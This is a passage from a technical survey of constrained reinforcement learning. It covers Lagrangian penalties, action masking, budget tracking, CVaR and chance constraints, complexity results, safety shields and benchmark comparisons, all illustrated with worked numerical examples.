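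All of the extra reward comes from the 20% of trips forced onto expensive routes. Without that rule, all three methods would choose the cheap route and earn 3. The best policy under the expected limit takes an expensive route half the time and earns 5.5, but none of the three methods finds it. The penalty reaches a safe policy at a lower λ, but it can be as conservative as a hard constraint.

On two Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15, Jiang and colleagues' version of soft actor-critic earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. CPO earned about as much but exceeded the limit. The soft actor-critic agent also rejected any action whose estimated future cost, added to the cost so far, would break the limit, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

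### Masking actions the agent can't afford

If the cost of each action is known in advance, the agent doesn't need a penalty. The designer can remove, or mask, every action that costs more than the remaining budget. In the two-action problem, the mask removes A once z reaches zero.

Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, use this for agents that may intervene in a system only a limited number of times. Their agent, MINT, also observes the lingering effects of earlier interventions. They require an action that uses none of the budget, usually doing nothing, so that the mask always leaves at least one action available. The agent provably never exceeds its budget, because the budget starts at zero or more and each permitted action uses no more than what is left. This holds from the first training step, however badly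 the agent has learned its task.

The mask covers only costs that the agent can calculate before acting. An insulin controller can count its remaining doses, but it can't predict with certainty whether a dose will lower blood sugar too far. Mguni and colleagues handle that risk separately, by simulating a few steps ahead and rejecting actions that lead to a prohibited state.

Their simulated tests include a warehouse with a budget of 60 interventions. PPO with the mask met 98.6% of demand, while PPO with a Lagrangian penalty met 61.5%. The 61.5% figure has a standard deviation of 37 points over five seeds, but both versions used the same learner, so the gap probably reflects how each enforced the budget. In a diabetes simulation, PPO with the Lagrangian penalty kept blood sugar in the target range only 11% of the time, compared with 91% for MINT. The constraint does not explain this gap well,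 because PPO with the mask managed only 13%. Mguni and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning algorithm.

A budget also changes how an agent should act. On HalfCheetah with 200 interventions per 1,000-step episode, MINT had an average return of 197, while a simpler agent with the same mask had 29. The simpler agent used two units of its budget per decision because it always used two control channels together, whereas MINT could use one at a time and act at twice as many steps. MINT also had a higher return with 50 and 100 interventions, although none of the three differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

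### Budgets for agents that learn from recorded data

A mask based on immediate costs can still let an agent enter a situation where high later costs are unavoidable. To address this, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action, which is the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after that action. They allow the action only if Q(s, a) is within the current budget. They call this budget-conditioned reachability and use it for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't experiment.

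Exact tracking of the budget fails when transitions are random. Suppose, without discounting, that the budget is 4 and an action costs 1. Half the time the action leads to a state from which the agent can finish at no further cost, and half the time to one where finishing costs at least 4. The lowest expected cost is 1 + 4/2 = 3, so the rule permits the action. But if the agent reaches the second state, it has 3 left and needs at least 4, so no permitted action remains.

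Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget b by

b′ = V(s′) + (b − Q(s, a))/γ,

where V(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state. The agent keeps its surplus over the minimum, which is 1 in the example, and adds it to whatever the new state requires. Its new budget is 1 in the lucky state and 5 in the unlucky one. The average is 3, the same as under exact tracking, and at least one permitted action always exists.

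This flexibility means the guarantee covers only expected cost, so the unlucky run may cost 6 in total, although the original budget was 4. The rule can also exclude the policy that earns the most under a limit on expected cost. In the earlier coin-toss example, the lowest possible cost is zero in both kinds of run, so each run gets the same budget and the agent earns 0.6 per step instead of the possible 0.8.

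The algorithm first learns Q and V from the recorded costs, ignoring reward. It then pairs each recorded action with random budgets large enough to permit it, and trains a reward-maximising policy on the resulting data. The cost estimates don't depend on the policy, so training doesn't oscillate as it might with a multiplier. But the proof assumes exact estimates, and errors in Q can allow actions that exceed the agent's budget.

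Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on 38 offline tasks, with three seeds, three cost limits and 20 test episodes per combination. In all three groups of tasks, it had the highest average reward of the methods whose average cost was within the limit. Its lead was small in two groups (0.38 against 0.36, and 0.58 against 0.57) and large in simulated driving (0.69 against 0.42).

They also trained it on recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. It completed 88% of voyages, compared with 73% for the best rival. Its rate of coming too close to other ships was 0.26, slightly higher than that rival's 0.23 but lower than the recorded human crews' 0.30.

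### Tracking violation in a task that never ends

A continuing task with an average limit has no total budget to count down from. The agent can instead track its cumulative violation v, which starts at zero and changes by cₜ − d at each step. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues used this variable in SA-CVI-UCB, an algorithm for average-reward problems in which the agent must learn the transition probabilities as it acts.

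The algorithm's regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy within the limit, and its total violation both grow in proportion to √T over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee a slower rate for both. Earlier efficient algorithms for the same class of problems reached only T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that rate gives 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

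**Why a changing multiplier blocked this rate.** An earlier algorithm by two of the same researchers splits the T steps into K blocks of H steps and updates the multiplier after each block. The excess in one block can be as large as H, so a single update can move the multiplier by ηH. The standard analysis bounds the resulting loss by

λ²/(2η) + ηKH²/2.

The first term is large when η is small, because the multiplier takes a long time to reach the right value, and the second is large when η is large, because each update can overshoot. The best η gives a loss of λH√K, which equals λ√(HT) because T = KH. Shorter blocks reduce this loss, but planning for each block as if the task ended there adds a roughly constant loss per block, or about T/H in total. The two losses balance when H is T^(1/3), at which point both are of order T^(2/3).

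Each change in the multiplier also alters the reward, and therefore every estimate of future value. This is a problem because the fast algorithms for unconstrained problems depend on those estimates changing little between updates.

**A fixed reward on a larger state.** SA-CVI-UCB avoids both problems by using the reward

r − (Φ(v′) − Φ(v)),

where v′ is the violation after the step. The function Φ, called a Huber potential, is zero when v is negative, equals Λv²/(2W) for v between 0 and W, and continues as a straight line with slope Λ beyond W. Its slope acts as a price on cost. The price rises as violation builds up and stops at Λ. The reward function itself never changes, because v is part of the state. And since the agent knows the cost of each action, it also knows how v will move, so the extra variable adds nothing to learn. A-CRL also gives its policy a record of past excess, but trains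 as though that record stayed constant, whereas SA-CVI-UCB plans for its changes.

Summing the adjustments cancels all the intermediate values of Φ, leaving the total reward minus Φ at the final violation. Yu and colleagues set W = √T and Λ to twice the largest possible optimal Lagrange multiplier, which they get from the Slater condition. Extra reward from breaking the limit can then never make up for a large final penalty. A purely quadratic Φ would also discourage violation, but its slope would be unbounded, and very large single-step penalties would worsen the rate.

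In the two-action problem, always playing B stays 0.4 units per step under the limit, so Λ is 2/0.4 = 5. For T = 10,000, W is 100 and the multiplier at violation v is 0.05v. It reaches its correct value of 1 at v = 20. Ignoring exploration, the agent plays A 60 times in the first block of 100 steps and 40 times in each later block. It ends 20 units over the limit of 4,000, with an average cost of 0.402. The excess grows as √T/5, so it would be 200 in a run of a million steps.

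The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent knows the rewards and costs in advance, and that the amount of room under the limit is known. The designer must also know how strongly the best policy's long-run totals depend on the starting state. The algorithm is "efficient" in the sense that its running time is polynomial, but that time grows as T^(5/2), where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, T^(5/2) is 10¹⁵, which must still be multiplied by the number of actions and the square of the number of states.

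Yu and colleagues tested a slightly modified version on a problem with eight states and two actions, over 32,000 steps and ten runs. It had lower regret and lower violation than the earlier multiplier-based algorithm, while the violation of two other baselines grew in proportion to time. For larger problems that describe states by features, they estimate that the approach would reach only T^(2/3), because the agent would have to learn a separate value estimate for each level of violation.

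## Limiting rare large losses

A hard budget can rule out an action because of one unlikely, high-cost outcome, while a limit on average cost allows disastrous episodes if enough others have low costs. Limits on the tail of the cost distribution are a compromise that lets some episodes exceed the budget but controls how often or by how much. Training an agent under such a limit usually takes both a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on the tail, and an added state variable, which gives the agent the episode's cost so far.

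### Calculating the worst tenth

For an episode with total cost X, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, write the earlier CVaR formula as

CVaR(X) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(X − ν, 0)]/(1 − α).

Here α is a confidence level, so α = 0.9 refers to the worst tenth of episodes. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) instead uses α for the tail fraction and would write 0.1 for the same limit. An engineer who copies 0.9 into that convention would control the worst 90% of episodes, which is little different from controlling the average.

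For the random policy in the ten-step example, whose average cost is 4, the earlier figure of 6.7 comes from trying different values of ν:

| ν | Average excess over ν | ν + excess/0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.235 | 7.35 |
| 6 | 0.069 | 6.69 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 7.14 |

The minimum is at ν = 6, and a direct count gives the same answer. The worst tenth of episodes consists of the 5.5% or so of all episodes with a cost of 7 or more, which average 7.26, and another 4.5% with a cost of exactly 6.

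### Why the price needs a memory

For a given ν, the Lagrangian applies no penalty to cost up to ν and a penalty of λ/(1 − α) to each unit above it. Suppose the average cost in the worst tenth of outcomes may be at most 4, and ν is 4. Each play of A after the fourth then adds a penalty of 10λ. For any λ above 0.1, the best plan is to play A four times and stop, which earns 4 and exactly meets the limit. To follow this plan, the agent needs both the penalty, which gives it a reason to stop, and the running total, which lets it count its plays of A.

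Chow and colleagues add a state s that starts at ν, a threshold that training adjusts, and follows s′ = (s − c)/γ. When the episode ends, the agent receives a penalty of λ max(−s, 0)/(1 − α). Sauté RL updates its remaining budget in the same way but starts it at the limit instead of ν.

A charge that arrives only at the end of an episode is hard to learn from. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) links this sparsity to workarounds such as capping rewards or changing the risk level in stages during training. Chávez and Li instead spread the charge over the episode. If f(x) is the charge for a total cost of x, a step that raises the total from x to x + c is charged f(x + c) − f(x). As in SA-CVI-UCB, the intermediate terms cancel, so the episode's total charge differs from the single end charge only by a constant. In the example, the agent is now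 charged 10λ when it plays A for the fifth time.

They also prove that when the agent's only goal is to minimise a risk measure of this kind, the best policy needs no randomness and depends on the past only through the running total. An older approach tracks a changing risk level instead of the total, but Chávez and Li note that its equations hold only for evaluating a given policy, not for finding the best one.

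### Three updates at different speeds

The main algorithm of Chow and colleagues adjusts the threshold, the policy and the price together. With the limit written as d, each iteration has four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the total cost of each.
2. Raise ν if more than a share 1 − α of the episodes cost at least ν. Otherwise lower it.
3. Take a policy-gradient step on the reward minus λ/(1 − α) times each episode's excess over ν.
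4. Add to λ a small multiple of ν + (average excess)/(1 − α) − d.

Suppose ν starts at 5 under the random policy. About 37% of episodes have a cost of at least 5, so ν rises. Once ν passes 6, only 5.5% of episodes reach it, so ν falls and settles at 6. The CVaR computed in the last step is then 6.7, which is 2.7 over the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier increases.

The threshold is updated fastest and the Lagrange multiplier slowest, so the earlier two-timescale argument extends to three timescales. This version learns from whole episodes and can run without the added state s, but its policy then can't respond when an episode is going badly. Two actor-critic versions observe s and also train a value estimate, which is updated even faster than the threshold.

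Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. They assume that episodes have a bounded length, the Slater condition holds, and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. For the actor-critic versions, they also assume that the value estimate's error vanishes and that the data follow the discounted occupancy measure. They point out that an agent simply following its policy doesn't produce such data. The theorem doesn't give the number of iterations needed or limit cost during training.

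A run can also get stuck outside the limit. Suppose a policy chooses A with a constant probability, and learning at a low λ raises that probability to 0.9. About 35% of episodes then cost 10, so the worst tenth cost 10 on average. At a probability of 0.85, 20% of episodes would cost 10, so the average for the worst tenth would be the same. A small change in the policy therefore doesn't reduce the CVaR, so its gradient is zero and raising λ has no effect. The algorithm doubles the upper bound on λ whenever λ reaches it, so here it would keep doubling the bound forever. The theorem doesn't allow for this outcome, although its stated assumptions don't exclude it. Starting with a higher λ would keep the policy out of this region.

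### Keeping the threshold outside the Lagrangian

Chow and colleagues optimise ν and the policy together inside the Lagrangian, which can create a duality gap. Suppose an agent chooses once per episode whether to take a job with a reward of 8 and a cost of 8, and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes must be at most 4. Taking the job with probability 0.05 gives a CVaR of 0.05 × 8/0.1 = 4 and an expected reward of 0.4, the highest the limit allows. But the dual function's minimum is 4, at λ = 1.

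The zero-gap proof relied on averaging two policies, but mixing two policies doesn't average their CVaRs. Never taking the job has a CVaR of 0 and always taking it has a CVaR of 8, but taking it half the time also has a CVaR of 8, rather than the average of 4. If ν is fixed, the charge is an ordinary expected cost and the gap disappears. At ν = 0, the limit becomes E[X]/0.1 ≤ 4, and the dual value is the correct 0.4. The solution is to apply the multiplier separately at each fixed ν and search over ν in an outer loop.

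*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* uses this partial Lagrangian relaxation for a whole family of risk measures. In terms of cost, an optimized certainty equivalent has the form

the minimum over ν of ν + E[g(X − ν)],

where the function g sets how heavily large costs count. Choosing g(u) = max(u, 0)/(1 − α) gives CVaR. Choosing g(u) = eᵘ − 1 gives ln E[eˣ] with X as the exponent, which counts every episode but gives expensive ones much more weight. For the random policy it equals 5.2, between the mean of 4 and the CVaR of 6.7.

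The relaxation is exact if the best threshold lies in a range of thresholds that all satisfy the Slater condition. In the job example, thresholds from 0 to 3 qualify because never taking the job stays strictly within the limit at each of them. A threshold of 5 doesn't, because the formula then gives at least 5 for every policy. A designer doesn't know the range in advance, so the paper recommends a sensible starting guess and a heuristic search. It leaves open whether strong duality holds without the condition. Duality can fail when ν is inside the Lagrangian, because the same gap appears in the paper's setting if the agent faces the job choice at every step.

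The paper applies its risk measures to the cost of single steps, not to the total for an episode. This removes the need for an added state, but the limit no longer directly controls the total. The random policy and the agent that plays A exactly four times both play A in 40% of steps. For both, the worst tenth of steps cost 1 on average, although only the random policy ever exceeds the budget of 4.

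In navigation tests with added noise, the method had zero cost on all four tasks. Its reward was 2.58 on Button, compared with 24.29 for PPO without a limit, and 13.56 on Goal, compared with 21.89. On Push, its reward was higher than PPO's. But each step in the navigation tests has a cost of either 0 or 1, and the CVaR of such a cost is the share of unsafe steps divided by the tail fraction, up to a maximum of 1. A limit below 1 is therefore a strict limit on the average cost, so these tests provide little evidence about tails. The velocity tests are more informative because speed varies continuously. In those tests, the learned threshold matched the speed at which the worst fraction of steps began.

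### Pricing the first violation

A chance constraint can limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. This differs from limiting a sum of per-step costs because only the first violation in an episode counts toward that probability. The ordinary state doesn't record whether a violation has already happened.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, add two flags to the state. The flag ξ is 1 as long as every state so far has been safe, and 0 from the first violation on. The flag ψ is the drop in ξ, so it equals 1 only at the first violation. Here is an episode with two unsafe steps:

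| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Still safe (ξ) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First violation (ψ) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of ψ is 1 if the episode ever becomes unsafe and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of a violation. The chance constraint becomes E[ψ₀ + ψ₁ + …] ≤ ε, which a Lagrange multiplier λ can handle like any other constraint on an expected sum. Here λ acts as a one-time penalty for becoming unsafe. A third variable added to the state stores γᵗ, because the task objective is discounted and the constraint is not.

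The penalty λ for an unsafe episode is fixed, so the agent has no incentive to limit further costs after incurring it. In the ten-step example, suppose an episode is unsafe if its total cost exceeds 4, and up to 5% of episodes may be unsafe. An agent that incurs the penalty does best to choose A all ten times, for a return of 10 − λ, while one that avoids it chooses A only four times, for a return of 4. A fixed penalty may suit a drone that is lost after its first crash, but not a robot that can hit a second person.

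Cordiano and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero under a Slater condition. They also claim that adjusting λ in ever smaller steps leads to a deterministic policy that is optimal and within the limit. The ten-step example contradicts this second claim. The best policy overspends in 5% of episodes and earns 4.3. At the correct λ of 6, the two deterministic plans tie, but one always overspends and the other earns only 4. The proof assumes that the violation probabilities of successive policies converge, whereas here they keep jumping between 0 and 1. Continuous noise, which is present in their own test, can make such ties less likely.

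In that test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target with at most a 10% chance of hitting an obstacle. From one starting point, the learned policy hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs, with a cost of 528. A predictive controller that planned against 25 random disturbance sequences hit it in 17% of runs, with a cost of 672. The costs differ partly because the learned policy takes the shortest path once it has hit the obstacle, and the predictive controller doesn't. The learned policy chose each action in 0.01 seconds, while the predictive controller took 2.94 seconds on average. The learned policy met the limit at 168 of 185 starting points, but at six the violation rate was between 20% and 71%. Cordiano and colleagues suggest approximation error and limited training data as possible causes.

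### What can be computed

Adding the running total of costs to the state can make a problem much larger, because every path may produce a different total. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) brings together complexity results on the main forms of limit. "Polynomial time" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

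| Limit | Exact solution, random policies allowed | Exact solution, deterministic policies only | What a polynomial-time approximation can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most d | Polynomial, by linear programming | NP-hard | Expected cost at most d + ε |
| Cost at most d in every episode | NP-hard | NP-hard | Cost at most d + ε in every episode |
| Cost above d with probability at most δ | NP-hard | NP-hard | Cost above d + ε with probability at most δ + ε |

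Even a small CMDP can be hard to solve when its constraint must hold almost surely, because the knapsack problem can be written in this form. Items with different values and weights arrive one at a time, and the agent accepts or rejects each one while keeping the total weight within a budget. Finding the most valuable selection is NP-hard.

McMahan's algorithm finds a policy with at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, but that policy may exceed the limit by up to ε. Some slack is unavoidable, since *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if a budget must hold exactly at every moment, computing even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in all but trivial cases. A designer who can't accept the slack can set the limit to d − ε instead of d. The resulting policy then stays within d, but its reward is only guaranteed to match or exceed that of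 the best policy for the stricter limit.

The algorithm also uses an added budget, but lets the agent choose how to divide it. For a limit on expected cost, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state so that the current cost plus the average of these budgets stays within the current budget. In the earlier coin-toss example, the agent could assign 8 to the runs in which A earns 2 and nothing to the others. This achieves the best reward of 0.8 per step, which Brahmanage and Kumar's budget rule did not reach. Rounding the budgets to a grid keeps their number manageable but introduces the error ε.

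*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) had already covered deterministic policies under expected, almost-sure and anytime limits. The 2025 results add chance constraints and combinations of different kinds of limit, as long as the number of limits is fixed. If that number grows with the size of the problem, finding a policy that even approximately meets all the limits can be NP-hard.

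These results show what is possible in principle. With one limit, the bound on computing time grows as H⁷S⁶A/ε³ for H steps, S states and A actions. For 100 steps, 100 states, two actions, costs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10²⁹ operations. A chance constraint requires more states, which raises the bound further.

### Estimating tails from few episodes

In a batch of 20 episodes, the worst tenth is two episodes. For the random policy, their average cost has a standard error of about 0.7, twice that of the whole batch's average cost. Estimating the worst tenth's average as precisely as the overall average takes about four times as many episodes, and the worst hundredth's takes about eight times as many. The estimate is also biased low, averaging 6.55 instead of 6.69, because the formula uses the ν that gives the lowest value for that particular batch.

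Training is also affected, because only episodes above the threshold contribute to the tail part of the policy gradient. If the limit is on the worst 1% of episodes, 82% of 20-episode batches contain none of them. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 simulated episodes per iteration for a purchasing problem of at most 20 steps, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a robot.

Chávez and Li's general upper bound for learning a near-optimal policy grows with 1/(tail fraction)², so moving from the worst tenth to the worst hundredth multiplies it by 100. The bound covers difficult cases, and the increase in the two-action problem is much smaller, partly because no episode there can have a cost above 10.

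Small tests can easily miss violations. The zero costs in the navigation tests above are averages over ten episodes, and ten episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%.

For chance constraints, Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, calculate how much data a guarantee requires. Let ρ be the safety margin, meaning the gap between the permitted probability of overspending and that of the policy used for comparison. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of sampled transitions is

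SA × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)].

The first term is the usual amount of data needed to estimate reward to within ε, and the second is the amount needed to certify safety. If the permitted probability is 5%, comparing with a policy that overspends 4.9% of the time takes 100 times as much safety data as comparing with one that overspends 4% of the time. Lu and Yi prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

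The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities once, adds a rounded remaining budget to the state, and works backwards to compute an upper bound on the probability of overspending. It can therefore use the same data to certify any policy it considers, without testing each one separately. If no policy passes, it returns "unresolved" instead of an unsafe choice.

The guarantee requires a simulator that can start from any state and action, and an environment where each action can lead to only a few next states. It also assumes that a planner can find the best certified policy, and Lu and Yi don't claim that this planning takes polynomial time.

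## Choosing a method and testing the result

Lagrangian methods and state augmentation need only a measured cost, so they suit environments that are hard to model well. With more knowledge of the system, an engineer can rule out unsafe actions instead of penalising them. For example, the engineer might know a robot's equations of motion or have a controller that always brings it to a safe stop.

### Limits inside the policy update

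Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from 2017, also learns from measured costs alone, but no multiplier carries over from one update to the next. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, describe each update as a small constrained problem. The new policy must have the highest predicted reward among those that stay close to the old policy πₖ and satisfy

C(πₖ) + E[A꜀]/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

The left side is the old policy's cost plus the change predicted from the cost advantages A꜀ of the new policy's actions. Suppose an update in the two-action problem can change p, the probability of playing A, by at most 0.05. Starting from 0.1, CPO raises p to 0.4 in six updates and stops, because any further increase would break the limit. With a neural network the prediction is approximate, so an update can exceed the limit, though CPO's theory bounds by how much.

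Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) first takes a step that ignores the cost, then moves the policy to the nearest one within the limit. Interior-point policy optimization adds log(d − C)/t to the reward, a term that falls without bound as the cost C approaches the limit d. In the two-action problem, the best p is then 0.4 − 1/t, or 0.35 for t = 20. The logarithm is undefined when the cost exceeds the limit, so training has to start from a policy that already meets the limit.

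### Filters, reachability and shields

A barrier function h measures the margin to danger in each state and is negative only in unsafe states. In a simple version, the margin may shrink by at most a fixed fraction of its current value per second. If h is a car's distance to a wall and the fraction is 0.5, the car may approach at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m away and up to 1 m/s when it is 2 m away, so it never reaches the wall. If the policy proposes a faster approach, a filter replaces the command with the nearest permitted one.

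The filter requires a model of how commands change the state. The barrier function must also respect the machine's physical limits. At a distance of 10 m and a speed of 5 m/s, the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² to keep to the rule. If it can't brake that hard, distance alone is not a valid barrier function. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) points out that finding and verifying a valid function gets much harder as the number of state variables grows, and that the result is often overcautious.

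The safety layer, from 2018, filters the agent's actions using a learned model that approximates the next step's cost as a linear function of the action. It picks the action nearest to the agent's proposal whose predicted cost is within the limit, but it predicts costs only one step ahead.

Lyapunov methods use an energy-like function that must keep falling as the system settles towards its target. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) combines such a function with a Lagrangian method. During training, a multiplier penalises the agent when the function fails to decrease, and in operation a projection corrects the agent's actions. A network learns the function, so the protection depends on how well the network has learned it.

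Reachability analysis asks which states still leave a way out. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. At 15 m from an obstacle it has hit nothing yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a safety value V as the worst violation that lies ahead under a policy:

V(s) = max(g(s), V(s′)).

Here g(s) is positive if state s is unsafe, and s′ is the next state. V keeps only the largest violation, whereas an ordinary cost value adds up costs over time. The states where V is at or below zero form the policy's feasible set, and the policy stays safe forever if it starts from one of them. An agent can learn V from experience, without equations of motion, but errors in V then cause errors in the boundary of this set. A hard budget also fits this form if g is the negative of the remaining budget.

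In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learned such a value from recordings of extreme driving and used it as the cost for a PID Lagrangian method. In simulation and on a real car on slippery ground, their agent reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the baselines.

A shield overrides the policy when a proposed action would be unsafe. Yun and colleagues' shield, PS2-RL, relies on a backup policy that steers the system to a small region where a verified controller can hold it. Before each action, the shield simulates the backup policy for a short time and permits only commands that leave the backup policy able to reach that region. The backup policy can be a neural network without a certificate, because the simulation checks it before each action.

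The test used a simulated drone that had to follow a vertical loop. The top of the loop was above a 3 m ceiling, so following the loop exactly would break the limit. Each method was trained ten times, with 1,000 test episodes per training run.

| Method | Uses the equations of motion | Safe episodes | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, multiplier | No | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | No | 70.0% | 10.62 |
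| Soft actor-critic, high fixed penalty | No | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| Barrier function | Yes | 100% | 3.71 |
| Earlier shield (MPS) | Yes | 100% | 1.99 |
| PS2-RL | Yes | 100% | 0.59 |

This comparison mostly shows the value of an accurate model, which the first three methods lacked. The high fixed penalty did far better than the adaptive multiplier, so the multiplier's poor result comes from its training on this task rather than an inherent limit of penalties.

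A policy trained with a filter comes to depend on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, no episode was safe. When they added it only after training, every episode was safe but tracking was 41–45% worse. *SAFTER* (2026) also found that training through the filter was important, and its method worked well in simulated and real environments with altered geometry.

Some shields learn the dynamics model from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) presents one that still requires a backup controller and a safe region computed in advance. In seven of ten cases, this shield had the highest average reward among the methods that strictly enforce the constraint.

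### A price for every state

Under a state-wise constraint, a single multiplier can't be right for every state. Suppose the agent in the two-action problem starts in one of two rooms and stays there. Action A earns a reward of 1 in the first room and 3 in the second, and the average cost in each room may be at most 0.4. The correct multiplier is 1 in the first room and 3 in the second. If the multiplier is 2 in both, the agent never plays A in the first room, where it could earn 0.4 per step within the limit, and always plays A in the second, where its average cost is 2.5 times the limit.

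With continuous states there are infinitely many multipliers, so a neural network (the multiplier network) has to compute each multiplier λ(s) from the state s. Yu and colleagues cap the network's output because the multiplier would otherwise grow without limit in states from which a violation is unavoidable.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier network makes the usual oscillation worse. Each multiplier still lags behind the policy, and now an error in one state spreads to similar states. Take the simple network λ(x) = wx, with a learning rate of 0.1. An excess of 1 at x = 2 should raise the multiplier there by 0.1, but gradient ascent raises w by 0.2. This raises the multiplier by 0.4 at x = 2 and by 0.2 at x = 1, where there was no excess. Safe states near a hazard are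 therefore penalized too heavily. Also, once the policy avoids a hazard, training data from it become rare, and updates for other states can erase the multiplier the network had learned for it.

Their remedy, ALaM, came out in May 2026 and changes two things. The first is a quadratic penalty, as in the augmented Lagrangian methods above. With F(s) as the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from state s, the policy faces an effective price of

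max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

which responds to a violation before the network has learned anything. The strength ρ grows by 1% whenever violations are too large, up to a maximum of 5. The second change is that the network learns this effective price as a target, by ordinary regression, in five small steps after every 200 policy steps. Where the target is positive, the first of these steps points in the same direction as gradient ascent. Any benefit must therefore come from holding the target fixed while the later steps correct the spillover.

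F counts unsafe steps, so it is never negative, and the target could never fall under the strict constraint F(s) ≤ 0. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.1 to avoid overcautious policies. With γ = 0.99, a state satisfies this limit even if a violation is certain to occur, as long as it is at least 230 steps away.

In tests with soft actor-critic on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each, ALaM had the best combined score for reward and cost. The plain multiplier and the plain multiplier network both oscillated strongly, while PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method oscillated less but often got less reward. A version of ALaM that used gradient ascent instead of regression was less stable, which supports the use of regression. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. The area around an obstacle where they were high widened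 as the agent sped up, matching its longer braking distance.

The comparison with two PPO-style methods, P3O and CRPO, is less informative because training lasted only 4 million steps, and such methods usually need many more. The convergence proof assumes that reward is concave and F convex in the policy. The example with two doors shows that even a simple MDP can violate this assumption, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual workaround, using occupancy measures, is hard to extend to their setting.

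### What shared benchmarks found

Safety Gym (2019) established the common tasks, and Safety-Gymnasium (2023) extended them. GUARD, also from 2023, has 72 test suites. They combine eight robots, tasks such as chasing targets, and hazards that stay still or move towards the robot. Zhao and colleagues built every method on the same base algorithm, TRPO, and set the permitted cost to zero.

None of the CPO or Lagrangian methods reached zero cost. In a comparison across four suites, Lagrangian methods had the lowest costs but lost a lot of reward on complex robots. CPO and PCPO kept nearly all the reward but violated the constraint more often, as CPO had in Ray and colleagues' tests. A multiplier network gave steadier rewards but higher costs than a single multiplier, especially on the Swimmer and Ant robots.

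The paper is inconsistent about methods that correct actions. In one passage they have lower costs than the Lagrangian methods, and in another they rank last on safety. Differences between robots may explain this. The safety layer worked well on a drone and a three-joint arm, where the cost is close to linear, but failed on the four-legged Ant.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison in *CRAX*, using a simulator that runs on graphics processors. They trained each method ten times for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a limit of 25 on average cost. The last column shows the number of tasks on which each method earned the most reward among the methods that stayed within the limit.

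| Method | Treatment of the limit | Within the limit, of 24 | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPO with PID | PID multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| PPO with Sauté | Remaining budget in the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Constrained update, like CPO | 20 | 6 |
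| CRPO | Alternates reward and cost steps | 14 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian is the most reliable choice here for staying within an average limit, although it rarely earned the highest reward. The reward ranking can change with settings unrelated to safety. On one task, lowering PPO's cap on changes in action probabilities from 30% to 10% raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with PID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS.

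Other comparisons are less favourable to Lagrangian methods. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks with hard constraints, *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that PPO-Lagrangian often collapsed to poor reward, poor safety or both, and that no method was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks. It measures the probability of safety, which a method that controls only the average is not designed to maximise.

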